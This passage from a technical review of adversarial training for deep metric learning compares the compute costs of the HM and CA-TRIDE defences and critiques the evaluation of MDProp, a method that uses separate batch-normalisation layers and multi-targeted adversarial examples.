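The count doesn't include how many images the attack perturbs. HM perturbs all three images of a triplet, while CA-TRIDE alternates between two and one, which averages half as many. CA-TRIDE also takes half as many steps, so in principle its attack needs only about a quarter of the computation. Tian and colleagues estimate that CA-TRIDE needs half as much computation as HM overall. But when they timed five runs of each on CUB with an RTX 3090 graphics card, CA-TRIDE took an average of 470 minutes, only 15% less than HM's 550.

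Even a program that passes all three images of the triplet through the network at every step, perturbed or not, should save nearly half the time, because it needs 17 pairs of passes instead of 33. Much of the training time must therefore go on other work, perhaps loading images, checking progress or calculating collapseness. Pass counts are useful for comparing attacks but are a poor guide to how many hours a developer will save.

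Zhou and Patel suggest that one backward pass could both perturb the images and update the weights, since HM's attack raises the triplet loss until it reaches its target. This would reduce the number of passes, but they left it for later work. Paket and Baytaş (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning*, cite the computation required for adversarial training as a reason to use a less demanding defense, which learns a non-linear projection of the embeddings.

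### Separate batch-normalisation layers

Training on perturbed images can also improve clean retrieval. *Advancing Deep Metric Learning Through Multiple Batch Norms And Multi-Targeted Adversarial Examples* (Singh, Kakizaki and Araki, 2022) reports that its method, MDProp, raised clean R@1 by up to 2.95% and made models up to 2.12 times as robust as conventionally trained ones.

MDProp builds on AdvProp, a method for classifiers based on the idea that adversarial training hurts performance on clean images because of batch normalisation. A batch-normalisation layer rescales its inputs using their mean and variance over the training images. Clean and perturbed images have different statistics, so averaging over both gives values that don't suit either kind. MDProp uses separate normalisation layers for clean images and for each kind of perturbed image, but shares all other weights. At search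 time, the model uses only the normalisation layers for clean images.

One kind of perturbed image moves towards a single image of another class. The other kind moves towards several at once:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \|f(x+\delta) - f(x_j)\|,$$

where the $T$ images $x_j$ belong to other classes and $T$ is between 2 and 10. If the attack works, the image's embedding lands where several classes overlap, and training then has to pull it back to its own class. Singh and colleagues got their best clean results by training on clean images and both kinds of perturbed image. Each update then takes at least five pairs of passes, one for the clean images and two for each kind of perturbed image.

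MDProp is hard to compare with ACT or HM mainly because its training attack takes only one step. The perturbation budgets matter less, since Singh and colleagues used 0.01 and 0.1 (about 2.6/255 and 25.5/255), on either side of the usual 8/255, and found the same trends with both. One-step EST keeps 62.3% clean R@1 on CARS, compared with 62.5% without a defense, so training against a weak attack can leave clean retrieval almost unchanged even with shared normalisation layers. MDProp improves on the undefended model's clean retrieval, but this is easier with a one-step attack than with a 32-step one.

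The test attack is also weak. It takes 20 steps towards one image of another class, and attacks of this type can leave correct results in place even when the model has no defense. For example, greedy top-1 misranking leaves an undefended ResNet-18 with an R@1 of 14.1% on CUB. MDProp's models also use different training losses and 128-dimensional embeddings instead of 512-dimensional ones. The two headline gains are the largest across several datasets, networks and settings.

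Another reason to doubt that MDProp would resist stronger attacks is that it computes training perturbations through the extra normalisation layers, but the finished model runs on the clean ones. The model people use has therefore never trained against attacks on itself. Training HM with separate layers at 8/255 and then attacking it through the clean layers would show whether the gain in clean retrieval survives when the training attack is strong enough to make the model robust.
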